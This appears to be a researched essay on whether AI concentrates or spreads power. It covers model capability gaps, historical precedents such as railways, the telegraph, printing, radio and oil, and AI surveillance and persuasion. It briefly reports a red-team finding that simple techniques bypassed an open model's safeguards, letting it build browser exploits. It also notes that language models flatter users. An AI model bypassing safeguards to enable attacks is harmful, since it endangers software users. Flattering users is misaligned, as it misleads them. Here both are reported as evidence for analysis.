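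Two experiments tested parts of this. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues trained a model to read the opinions of a small group in Britain, draft a statement the group might share and revise it after hearing criticism. Across 5,734 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups often moved closer together. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle and colleagues had 1,574 Americans discuss gun control online with someone who disagreed, while a model suggested rewordings that would show more understanding of the other person. The conversations improved, but people's views on gun policy did not shift systematically. The results are encouraging, though the preference for the model's statements was modest and both experiments were too short to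 show how relying on such help for years affects people.

The more people a summary covers, the greater the risk that it leaves out some of their views. If 10,000 people write 200 words each, one person would need about 133 hours to read everything. A 1,000-word summary takes a few minutes to read, but a view shared by 100 people would get only ten words if the space were divided in proportion. Enríquez and colleagues note that models already tend to under-represent minority views. Whoever configures the summary therefore gains influence over what the group believes its members think.

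People might also stop forming their own views. Krier would let personal agents debate policy on their owners' behalf and delegate votes topic by topic. Enríquez and colleagues reject this, arguing that deliberation is valuable largely for its effect on participants, who discover concerns they had not considered, have to justify their views and sometimes change their minds. An agent that argues from a record of what its owner thought last year can reach a compromise without her learning that there was another side. Even an assistant that only helps her write may flatter her, and Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to agree with their users in ways that reinforce extreme views.

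### How far behind the best model everyone else is

Giving everyone AI agents would help weaker parties less if stronger parties had much better ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. When the weights of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro were released on 4 November 2026, it matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

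The gap is wider in computer security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for a model released in June, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. The overall gap has been fairly steady, averaging about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

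A few months can mean a substantial difference in what the models can do. Mozilla drew on tests by METR, a non-profit that rates models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and open models trail by about 4.4 months, so the ratio between them is

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can manage a twelve-hour task, the best open one can manage a task of about seven hours. Whether this gap matters depends on the task. Once an open model can check a lease reliably, a better model adds little, so a tenant who uses the open one has permanently caught up. In a negotiation, a lawsuit or a cyberattack, success also depends on the other side's ability, so someone whose model is always four months behind stays at a disadvantage.

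These figures compare only models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Companies also withhold some finished models from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of critical software, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues explain in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If a company's private model were six months ahead of its public one, someone using Kimi would be about nine months behind the company.

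Running a model is also harder than downloading it. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, the weights of Kimi K3, an earlier version, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. On a general index, the best open model of any size scored only three points below the closed leader. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Most people who want the strongest open model must therefore rent it from a hosting company, though they can change hosts without changing models.

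### Who gets paid for AI

Most of the money goes to a few suppliers of closed models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts only four substantial suppliers. Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation finding that, from May to September 2025, closed-model suppliers took 96 per cent of model revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models.

Revenue figures make AI use look more concentrated than it is, because open models are cheaper. If open models cost a tenth as much per word as closed ones, they could process about 29 per cent of the words and earn only 4 per cent of the revenue. By August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter were open. However, in a Mozilla survey reported in Infobae's *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used open models but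 only 51 per cent had put one into a working product, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. The survey's analyst attributed this to a lack of mature tools and support.

In Emerson's terms, a supplier's power over its customers depends on what they could switch to, even if few ever do. A good open model limits what closed suppliers can charge or demand, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. But developers can decline to release the next version, and a user whose fallback is a model that nobody updates would fall further behind each month. Seven of those eight popular open models came from China, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it.

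### The same model, with 1,000 times as many copies

Even if the gap between models disappeared, their users could be far from equal. Krier observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, but a billionaire can pay for many more copies of an agent. Suppose a tenants' association runs 10 copies of a model and a national landlord runs 10,000 copies of the same one, each side looking for a decisive weakness in the other's case. If each copy has an independent chance q of finding one, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is

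1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is one in 1,000, the association has about a 1 per cent chance of success, while the landlord has a 99.995 per cent chance. To match that with ten copies, the association would need a model that succeeded 63 per cent of the time, over 600 times as often as the current one. Comparing benchmark scores would not reveal this difference, because both sides use the same model.

The calculation exaggerates the advantage in one respect, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things. Extra copies also add little to a small job, such as explaining one lease, and matter most for searching, trying many strategies, and dealing with thousands of people at once. The weaker side can pool its resources. Together, 1,000 associations with ten copies each would have as many copies as the landlord. They would first have to agree on who pays and who decides, though AI might help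 by making bargaining easier. They would still lack the landlord's records and legal rights, which is one reason Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that making AI widely available spreads power.

### Cheaper attacks and cheaper defence

Small criminal groups can also gain capabilities from AI. Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but Epoch AI also found the model capable of serious attacks. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases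 of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

Such capabilities spread quickly once a closed model has them. In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, which prompted international warnings. Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, so anyone could expect to be able to download a similarly capable model between August and November, and GLM-5.3 fits that timing. All these results come from tests, which don't measure how often criminals use such models.

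Defenders gain from open models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts them, used an earlier Zhipu model to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's defences also help only if someone installs them, and a village clinic is less likely than a bank to employ someone to do that. Much of the harm from spreading these capabilities may therefore fall on the weaker parties who, in the hopeful view, should benefit.

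Developers can delay the harm by releasing a model to defenders first. Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose, and the organisations it trusted found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had made strong capabilities of the same kind available to anyone. While such a head start lasts, only a few organisations have the best models, and the company chooses which ones. The clinic can still benefit without using the model, as long as it installs the updates before somebody spends $1,000 working out which vulnerabilities they fix.

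## What earlier technologies did to power, relationships and goals

All four views rely on historical comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did, Drago and Laine compare it to oil, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended rights to people they needed as soldiers. People who hope that AI will help the weak often mention the printing press. Each comparison holds only if the earlier technology caused the change and AI resembles it in the respect that mattered. Historians and economists have tested the first condition for several technologies, with mixed results.

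### The stirrup and feudalism

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White traced feudalism to the stirrup. Stirrups let a rider hold a lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the horse behind it. Horses, armour and years of training were expensive, so in the eighth century the Frankish ruler Charles Martel took land from the Church and gave it to men who would fight for him on horseback. In White's account, this exchange of land for service grew into the feudal order.

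Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked the argument within a year. Bernard Bachrach later reviewed the evidence on Martel's wars and argued that Martel relied mainly on foot soldiers and sieges, and that archaeologists had found few stirrups in Frankish graves of the period. Other peoples had stirrups without the same result. The Avars used them in central Europe before the Franks did, and the Anglo-Saxons had them but fought on foot at Hastings in 1066.

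White answered that a new device only opens a door and compels nobody to enter, an image Jedlička borrowed by way of Alex Roland. But this answer undermines much of the theory, because if a people needed stirrups, spare land and a ruler who wanted heavy cavalry, then the land and the ruler explain feudalism at least as well as the stirrup does.

### Railways and mass armies

The argument about soldiers' rights is that something made states need very large armies, and this need led rulers to give soldiers something in return.

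*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) tested the first step. Before railways, supplies were hard to transport, so armies mostly ate what they found on the way. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Railways made it possible to supply much larger armies, and the telegraph let generals command them.

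The data cover the size of the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, with 443 observations, each for one country in one year of war.

| Century | Average wartime force | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They then compared each country's forces before and after three dates. The size of the forces hardly changed after 1789. After 1859, when France first made serious use of railways in a war, forces were larger by about 2 million on average. After 1970, when effective cruise missiles became available, forces were smaller by nearly 1.2 million.

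The last result bears on the main rival explanation, which is that the French Revolution created mass armies by inspiring citizens to fight for the nation. Revolutionary France did raise 732,000 men in 1794, twice its previous peak, but the French army of 1918 was 6.6 times the size of Napoleon's in 1812. Nationalism may have helped later. Onorato and colleagues used literacy as a rough measure of nationalism and found that literacy was associated with larger armies only in countries with extensive railways.

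Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments under military threat tended to nationalise their railways, and that nationalised railways then added less track than private ones. This counts against the possibility that governments built railways because they were planning a war and already wanted a large army. A comparison of Britain's army and navy also supports the view that railways helped armies grow. Between 1813 and 1917 the army grew by 1,231 per cent, while the navy, which didn't rely on railways to move its forces, grew by little more than 150 per cent.

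The size of the effect is less certain. Among the great powers, each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops. In a wider sample of 60 countries since 1816, the increase was 7,000 to 11,000. Track length accounts for most of the rise in army size after 1859, but less than half of the rise in the share of the population in the military. The missile result is even weaker, because it disappears when both world wars are left out of the data. It has some historical support, though, because Soviet planners in the late 1970s feared that American precision weapons would ruin their plan to push a mass army across Europe.

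Transport technology first made states need more people and may later have made them need fewer. Anyone who says that technology in general strengthens or weakens ordinary people has to explain which of these two cases AI resembles.

### Whether needing soldiers won people rights

Before railways, better-off men could usually avoid conscription, often by paying a substitute. Austria ended such exemptions in 1868 and Russia in 1874, though Prussia had formally done so in 1813. Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue in a working paper (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017) that governments with conscript armies provided more public goods and took less for themselves so that people would accept fighting. These governments also tried to make the population more alike, which some people would not have seen as a benefit.

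Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, looked for the effect on voting. Their data cover 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, and 47 occasions when a government extended it to men of a lower class. From their model they estimated the chance of an extension in any one year:

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
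| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

If the chance in each year were independent of other years, a country would have a 40 per cent chance of extending the vote during a four-year war with conscripts, and a 6 per cent chance without them. Conscription in peacetime made no statistically significant difference. Men seem to have gained the vote when the state required them to risk their lives, and not simply because it conscripted them.

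Such a link could exist because governments offered the vote in return for service, or because they feared a revolution by armed men. If fear was the reason, the effect should have been strongest just after a war, when soldiers came home with nothing to keep them busy, and other democratic reforms should have followed too. Ingesson and colleagues found neither pattern. Hardly any state conscripted women, so they also checked extensions of the vote to women alone, and found no positive effect. Canada traded the vote for service unusually directly in 1917, when it needed conscripts and few people wanted conscription. It gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21.

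Their German example is weaker. The new German Empire let all men over 25 vote in 1871, just after the Franco-Prussian War, but the North German Confederation had used the same rule since 1867. Vesperoni offers a different explanation in *Democracy and International Conflict*. Poorer citizens pay less of the tax for weapons, so an elite that lets them decide on military spending gets a better-armed country. That reasoning should also apply to countries with volunteer armies, where Ingesson and colleagues found no wartime rise in extensions of the vote. But 47 extensions in nearly two centuries is a small sample, and the wartime estimate depends on only some of them.

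Less encouragingly, Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies had no fewer coups than others. That casts doubt on a common view, shared by some who worry about robot soldiers, that ordinary soldiers protect democracy because they can refuse to join a coup. Conscripts did refuse to help French officers overthrow Charles de Gaulle, but Chile's army used conscripts in the coup of 1973. The researchers suspect that officers' attitudes matter more, partly because conscripts have trouble coordinating a refusal. Replacing conscripts with machines might therefore remove less protection against coups than many people expect, and replacing officers might remove more.

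People can keep rights they won in exchange for military service after the state stops needing them as conscripts. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote from the men it no longer called up. But both states still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if a government stopped needing them in every role at once.

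### The telegraph and the envoy's freedom

The telegraph changed the relationship between foreign ministries and their ambassadors. Lord Palmerston exclaimed "this is the end of diplomacy" when he received his first diplomatic telegram in the 1860s, according to *H-Diplo Review Essay 516* (Spokojny, 2023). *Under the Wire* (Steury, 2004), a review of the historian David Paull Nickles's book of the same name, explains that ambassadors had been free to act because a letter home took weeks or months. Once a message took less than a day, foreign ministries could send more instructions, demand more reports and make the decisions themselves.

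Britain's legation in Japan is a good test of this, because letters there and back took more than four months. *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century* (Nicholls, 2009) compares three heads of the legation. In 1864 one of them, Sir Rutherford Alcock, organised a fleet to destroy the guns of a clan that had closed a strait to foreign ships. The foreign secretary heard of the plan and wrote to recall Alcock and warn him against force, but the fleet attacked before the letters arrived.

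The cable reached Japan at the start of the 1870s. In July 1875 Alcock's successor, Sir Harry Parkes, telegraphed that Russia and Japan might be about to attack Korea, and urged the navy to seize a Korean harbour at once. The Foreign Office wired its ministers in Berlin and St Petersburg, who had heard no such rumours, and ordered Parkes to drop the idea. Nicholls thinks that without the cable Parkes would very likely have gone ahead.

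Yet ordinary business hardly changed for thirty years. A telegram to London cost 11 francs a word in 1875 and still cost 7.70 in 1897, and operators often garbled the code. Sir Ernest Satow, who held the post from 1895 to 1900, used the telegraph constantly, but when he asked the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, for directions, Salisbury told him little more than to concentrate on trade. Ministers took over the decisions only around 1901, when they wanted an alliance with Japan, and the envoy then mostly delivered drafts.

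One remote post can't represent all diplomacy, and readers of Nickles disagree about what he found. Nicholls reads him as concluding that telegraphy devastated envoys' independence, while Publishers Weekly's *Under the Wire* says he found that it did not always do so. Steury suspects that diplomats complained more than they suffered, and notes that steamships and railways were also speeding up letters. Individual ambassadors still mattered. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of a study by David Lindsey describes two American ambassadors from the First World War period, one in London who helped relations with his hosts and one in Berlin who contributed to the breakdown of relations there.

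After the telegraph arrived, some envoys came to want less independence. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* records that Sir Horace Rumbold, Britain's ambassador in Vienna, complained of officials who were "content to be at the end of the wire".

Naval commanders faced the same change later. In the Spanish-American War of 1898, Washington could exchange messages with American ships in Haiti in as little as twelve minutes, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Telegraphy and Cable Cutting*. In the Philippines, however, Admiral George Dewey cut the cable from Manila to Hong Kong, and messages then had to travel part of the way by ship. Before 1914 the British Admiralty used intercepted radio signals to plot the position of ships and passed the results to its fleets. According to Naval Gazing (2018), this degree of control challenged the traditional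 deference to commanders at sea and made enemies for Admiral Fisher, who introduced it. The equipment could not always support such control. The Strategist's *War at sea 1914-15* (2015) explains that the navy's exercises were too rare and too short to reveal how badly radio could fail.

The telegraph also made governments depend on whoever owned the wires. After the Royal Navy cut Germany's cables, the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent an offer of alliance to Mexico over lines that Britain controlled. British codebreakers read it, and its publication in March 1917 helped bring the United States into the war. A ministry that sends its plans to an AI model run by an outside company takes a similar risk that someone else will read them.

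The delay in Japan may be a poor guide to AI. The cable could carry an order in hours, but somebody in London still had to know enough about Japan to write a sensible one, and the few people who might have were busy. An AI system that reads every despatch and drafts a reply would remove that shortage of knowledge and time. Ministers would still need a reason to interfere, and for most of those thirty years they didn't have one.

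### Printing and the number of printers

Before 1450 a man needed about a year to copy a Bible, according to *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), a set of Boston University lecture slides. Presses removed most of that labour. By Dittmar's count, printers had set up in some 200 of more than 1,000 European cities by 1500. Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* found that these cities grew 60 per cent faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities.

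Dittmar tested whether printers had simply chosen cities that were about to prosper, and found that the chosen cities had no earlier advantage. The link between printing and growth also held when Dittmar used cities' distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg had developed his press. Cities nearer Mainz tended to get presses earlier, so this comparison isolates the effect of the press if distance affected growth only through printing.

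City growth is a gain in capacity, though, and reveals little about who gained power over whom. Jared Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014) addresses that question more directly. It also uses distance from Mainz, and estimates that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. This effect is plausible because reformers could print pamphlets faster than bishops could suppress them. But Mainz is in the part of Europe where the Reformation began, so cities near it may have turned Protestant for reasons other than printing. If Protestant cities also grew at a different rate, the same problem would affect the estimate for growth.

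Printing did not have the same consequences in China. Printers there had movable type around the year 1000, but the method saved much less because the Chinese script has thousands of characters. The Ottoman government licensed no press for Turkish books in Arabic script until 1727, so readers of Turkish went without printed books, which were common a few hundred miles away.

Europe had no authority that could license every press. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* follows more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities between 1454 and 1600. When an owner died early, the firm's output fell sharply, but new firms moved in and the city ended up with more competition. The hopeful view of AI depends on similar competition among many independent suppliers. Millions of people using models from four or five companies would have cheap access to AI, as Luther's readers had cheap copies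 of his work, but they would not have the equivalent of thousands of independent presses. Open-weight models that many firms can host are closer to the European case.

### Radio in Germany before and after January 1933

Radio had the opposite effect, because a few transmitters served a whole country and the state could control them all. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and co-authors, 2015) examines what happened when that control changed hands. At the end of the 1920s, the Weimar government introduced pro-government political news, and it kept the Nazis largely off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party controlled the transmitters for the five weeks before the last competitive election.

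The researchers calculated how strong the radio signal should have been in each place from the location of the transmitters and the terrain between. Simply comparing people who owned radios with people who didn't would have been misleading, because owners tended to be richer and to live in cities. While the Weimar government controlled the news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where reception was good. In the campaign of early 1933, the effect reversed. Permanent differences between the places can't easily explain the reversal, since the hills and transmitters were the same in both periods. But the campaign also brought arrests and street violence, which may have been worse in some places than in others.

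Radio later helped the Nazi party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews. The broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and had the opposite effect where anti-Semitism had historically been weak.

An estimate of "the effect of radio" that averaged the two periods might have been close to zero, hiding two large and opposite effects. The same could happen with AI assistants. A new owner, or a government able to give the present owner orders, could change what an assistant tells millions of people overnight, while the device they use seemed the same.

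### Oil income and democracy

The comparison behind the intelligence curse depends on whether oil harms democracy, which researchers have debated for 25 years. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. Ross proposed three reasons. Governments with oil can tax lightly and spend freely, so people demand less of them. These governments can also afford more police and soldiers. Finally, oil brings wealth without the education and skilled work that usually come with wealth and make people harder to rule.

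Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that countries with much oil may differ from others in ways nobody has measured. Weak institutions could also cause reliance on oil. For example, a country might export $10 billion of oil and produce $90 billion of everything else. If a bad ruler halved the rest of the economy, oil would rise from 10 to 18 per cent of output without any increase in oil exports. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over much longer periods, including the years before they had oil. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as their reliance grew, and in some tests they became more democratic.

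Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's data. They argued that the long period hid a change in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. Before then, much of the profit had gone abroad. Afterwards it went to the rulers, and oil did make authoritarian countries less likely to become democracies. This reply fits the proposed mechanism well, but researchers who can choose when an effect begins are more likely to find one.

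On this reading, who receives the oil income matters more than having oil. In late 2026 the leading AI companies are private, and governments get only a share of their earnings through taxes, so most countries resemble the oil producers of 1960 more than those of 1980. The comparison with oil would be much closer if a government owned its country's AI industry or could take most of the industry's profit. Oil also mostly kept existing autocracies in power, which is different from turning a settled democracy into an autocracy.

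### Rules for comparing AI with an earlier technology

A comparison is worth more if it answers four questions:

- **Which limit did the technology remove?** "Railways changed war" is too vague to test. "Armies could no longer outgrow their food supply, and then they could" predicts that armies will grow and navies much less.
- **Does the timing fit?** The change should follow the removal of the limit. A delay is no refutation, but it needs a reason, such as the price of telegrams to Japan.
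- **Who had the technology without the effect?** The Anglo-Saxons had stirrups and the Chinese had movable type. What they lacked is part of the cause.
- **Who controlled it?** German radio had opposite effects within a few months because its controllers changed.

Makrehchi's list of past upheavals shows how little detail such comparisons can include. In the entry on printing, Makrehchi identifies the cost of copying as the limit before the press, credits the press with catalysing the Reformation, and adds that it took decades to spread. The entry doesn't mention China or who owned the presses, so it gives no reason to expect AI to weaken today's authorities rather than strengthen them.

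The same rules apply to comparisons that count against AI. Anyone who argues that AI will undo the soldiers' bargain should check whether citizens lost any rights in countries that came to rely on small professional forces. The British and American examples suggest that citizens can keep their rights after such a change.

AI may still differ from all these technologies by extending a ruler's reach without creating new groups of people whom the ruler needs. Earlier tools did both. Railways let states send millions of men to war, but states still depended on those men to go. The telegraph gave ministries more control over embassies, but it also made much more work for the clerks who encoded and decoded the messages. The punched-card census needed people to punch the cards. Shevlane and Dafoe observe more generally that restrictions have long depended on a mixture of human and machine labour,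 with machines taking a growing part.

Oil and guided missiles are the closest precedents for AI, because they let a small workforce produce a large income or a great deal of force. The evidence about them is also the most disputed, so history is least informative about the situation that worries people most. Both also replaced people in only one role, since states with missiles still needed tax inspectors and states with oil still needed soldiers.

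AI could take over the operating work in many roles at once. Dewey could cut the telegraph cable at Manila because he was there, commanding the ships. If software both receives orders and carries them out, no officer is in a position to do the same.

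## Whether monitoring and persuasion at scale change how states relate to citizens

Earlier technologies give only a rough idea of how governments will use AI to monitor or persuade people on a large scale, but researchers have begun to measure some of this use directly. Most of their evidence on surveillance is about cameras and location records, which computers could search before language models could read people's messages.

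### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether unrest then declines. It compares news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts awarded to makers of facial recognition. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

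When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure varies, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next three months. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

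The effect on later unrest was harder to measure. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain helped to predict whether people in a given prefecture would protest too. The researchers could then see how prefectures with more and less police AI came through periods that favoured unrest. Leaving aside fixed differences between places and periods, their basic estimate was

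U = 0.92W − 0.008A − 0.23WA

where U is unrest, W is how strongly conditions favoured it, and A is how much facial recognition the police had already bought, all in standard deviations from the average. If A is 0, conditions one standard deviation more favourable than average raise unrest by 0.92. If A is 1, they raise it by only 0.69, about a quarter less. Where police had built up both AI and cameras, the reduction was at least half.

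In an average period, when W is 0, the same extra AI lowers unrest by only 0.008. So facial recognition seems to have made surges of protest smaller while hardly changing the usual level.

When hospitals, schools and other public bodies bought AI, it had no detectable effect, which suggests that the result is not simply due to some places being richer or better run. Cameras without AI also had no detectable effect. But the main estimate is imprecise. In two of its four versions, a result this large would occur by chance 5 to 10 per cent of the time if police AI made no difference. The police also chose how much AI to buy, and departments that bought more may have tightened control in other ways that the researchers could not observe.

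A count of protests can't show why people stayed at home. They might have been afraid, the police might have detained the organisers first, or officials might have dealt with complaints sooner. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Weakening surges of protest by a quarter extends a power the police already had. The state's relationship with citizens would change in kind if officials no longer needed to answer the complaints behind the protests, but the study does not measure whether this has happened.

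In the two years after winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police demand in China may therefore have helped to develop tools that other governments can buy.

### Six systems under different governments

Evidence from China can't show what elected governments do with such technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a June 2026 study, follows six AI systems from first proposal to latest use, drawing on audits, contracts, leaked material and journalists' investigations.

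| System | Place | Purpose | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads number plates in more than 6,000 cities | Officers give vague reasons for searches |
| Facial recognition vans | Britain | Look for suspects in public places | Operators have wide discretion |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flagged possible welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
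| Lavender | Gaza | Identified people for the Israeli army to target | Analysts barely checked the results |
| IJOP | Xinjiang, China | Combines personal records to find "threats" | Arbitrary signs can lead to detention |
| Sfera | Moscow | Lets metro passengers pay with their faces | Police use it against protesters |

The researchers found that democracies and autocracies share many of the features that help governments abuse monitoring systems, though they had expected these features to differ. In both, police could use records that other offices had collected for other purposes, staff could skip required checks, and the law had gaps. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the security services, while Britain relied on a patchwork of recommendations about facial recognition.

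Governments often promise that a person will make the final decision, so it matters when that person skips the checks. The Israeli army stated that analysts verified the targets proposed by Lavender, an AI system. Journalists reported that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was male. At that speed, one analyst could approve 180 names an hour. With Lavender's reported error rate of 10 per cent, about 18 of those would be wrong, and such a brief check would catch few of the errors.

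Moscow offers the clearest sign of a changed relationship between a state and its citizens. The city presented Sfera, which uses cameras at metro entrances to recognise faces, as a modern way to pay fares. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them just before large public holidays, ahead of any planned protest. Police could always arrest known opponents, but finding many of them within a few days would once have taken a large number of officers. Sfera makes keeping opponents off the streets for a holiday a practical aim.

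Some of the similarity between regimes comes from the study's design. The researchers chose systems used for surveillance, policing or control of information, and looked for features that enable abuse. They left features that restrain abuse for later research. Six cases also can't show how common the problems are. The study is good evidence that democracies build systems open to abuse, but weak evidence that the form of government makes no difference.

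The cases suggest that the form of government matters a good deal once a system has failed. Amsterdam is the only one of the six places where officials are confirmed to have shut their system down. They piloted the system, SlimmeCheck, worked with outside evaluators and disclosed the results, then abandoned it after audits found bias and tests showed it did worse than the existing procedure. The Chinese government has not disclosed the results of IJOP's pilot.

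### Errors that mislead the government

Other systems have continued in use despite serious errors, which restrain a government only if somebody can hold it accountable for them. Several American police databases are routinely out of date or wrong, so number-plate cameras are more likely to lead officers to stop innocent drivers. IJOP uses advanced AI to collect images, but the police detain people according to simple rules, and the signs of danger it looks for have included changes in facial expression. Lavender counted frequent changes of phone or address against people in Gaza, although war forces many people to make them.

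A government can still be harmed by believing its own records. People who know what a system counts as disloyal will avoid doing it, so the records will make the population look more loyal than it is. In 2022 Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI could reinforce an autocrat's mistaken beliefs in this way. The risk is highest for rulers who have silenced the journalists and critics who might have corrected them. These rulers have a reason to distrust their tools, but that may do little for their citizens, since a ruler surprised by a protest may respond with more force than one who expected it.

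### What the Stasi's informers did to trust

East Germany monitored its citizens on a large scale without AI. In the 1980s, about one person in a hundred kept an ordinary job while informing on friends, neighbours and colleagues for the Stasi, the secret police. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) tests whether this spying still affected people after East Germany ceased to exist in 1990.

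The Stasi might have recruited more informers where people already distrusted one another. To separate cause from effect, Lichter and colleagues compared counties on either side of district borders. Each district's Stasi office had its own approach to surveillance, so the density of informers could change sharply at a border. Districts could not make laws, so most other policies should have been the same on both sides.

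In counties where the density of informers was one standard deviation higher, a difference of over a third of the average density, trust in strangers was 0.1 standard deviations lower and people's inclination to retaliate against unkind treatment was 0.18 standard deviations higher. People there were also less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. They earned €84 less a month and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. The effects on trust appeared before the economic ones, which fits the researchers' explanation that distrust caused the economic damage. Lichter and colleagues again found persistently lower trust in other people in the version they published in 2021.

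These figures compare heavily watched places with less heavily watched ones, so they do not measure the Stasi's effect on East Germany as a whole. But they show that surveillance by one state can change how citizens deal with the state that replaces it. Citizens were still less willing to take part in politics under democratic governments that had never employed these informers.

AI surveillance may harm trust between neighbours less than informers did, because informers were often people their victims knew and trusted. But it may still harm trust in the state, since people may resent being watched, whether by a person or a machine. A government with AI could also watch many more people closely, because it wouldn't have to recruit one person in every hundred as an informer.

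The Stasi's history also shows that surveillance doesn't necessarily make a government safe. East Germany had one of the densest surveillance networks any state had built, yet dissent grew during the 1980s and the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. Informers could report that people were unhappy, but the government still had to address the causes.

### Persuasion in a survey and in an election

A government that could persuade people would have less need to frighten them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments on how well AI can persuade, with almost 77,000 participants in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with a control group, a typical conversation moved people about 9 points towards the model's side, and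 the most persuasive combination of methods moved them about 16.

In experiments, training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, so a file on every citizen would have been of little use. This counts against one part of the view that AI strengthens those in power, which is Shevlane and Dafoe's expectation that AI would help them by predicting which message would work on each person.

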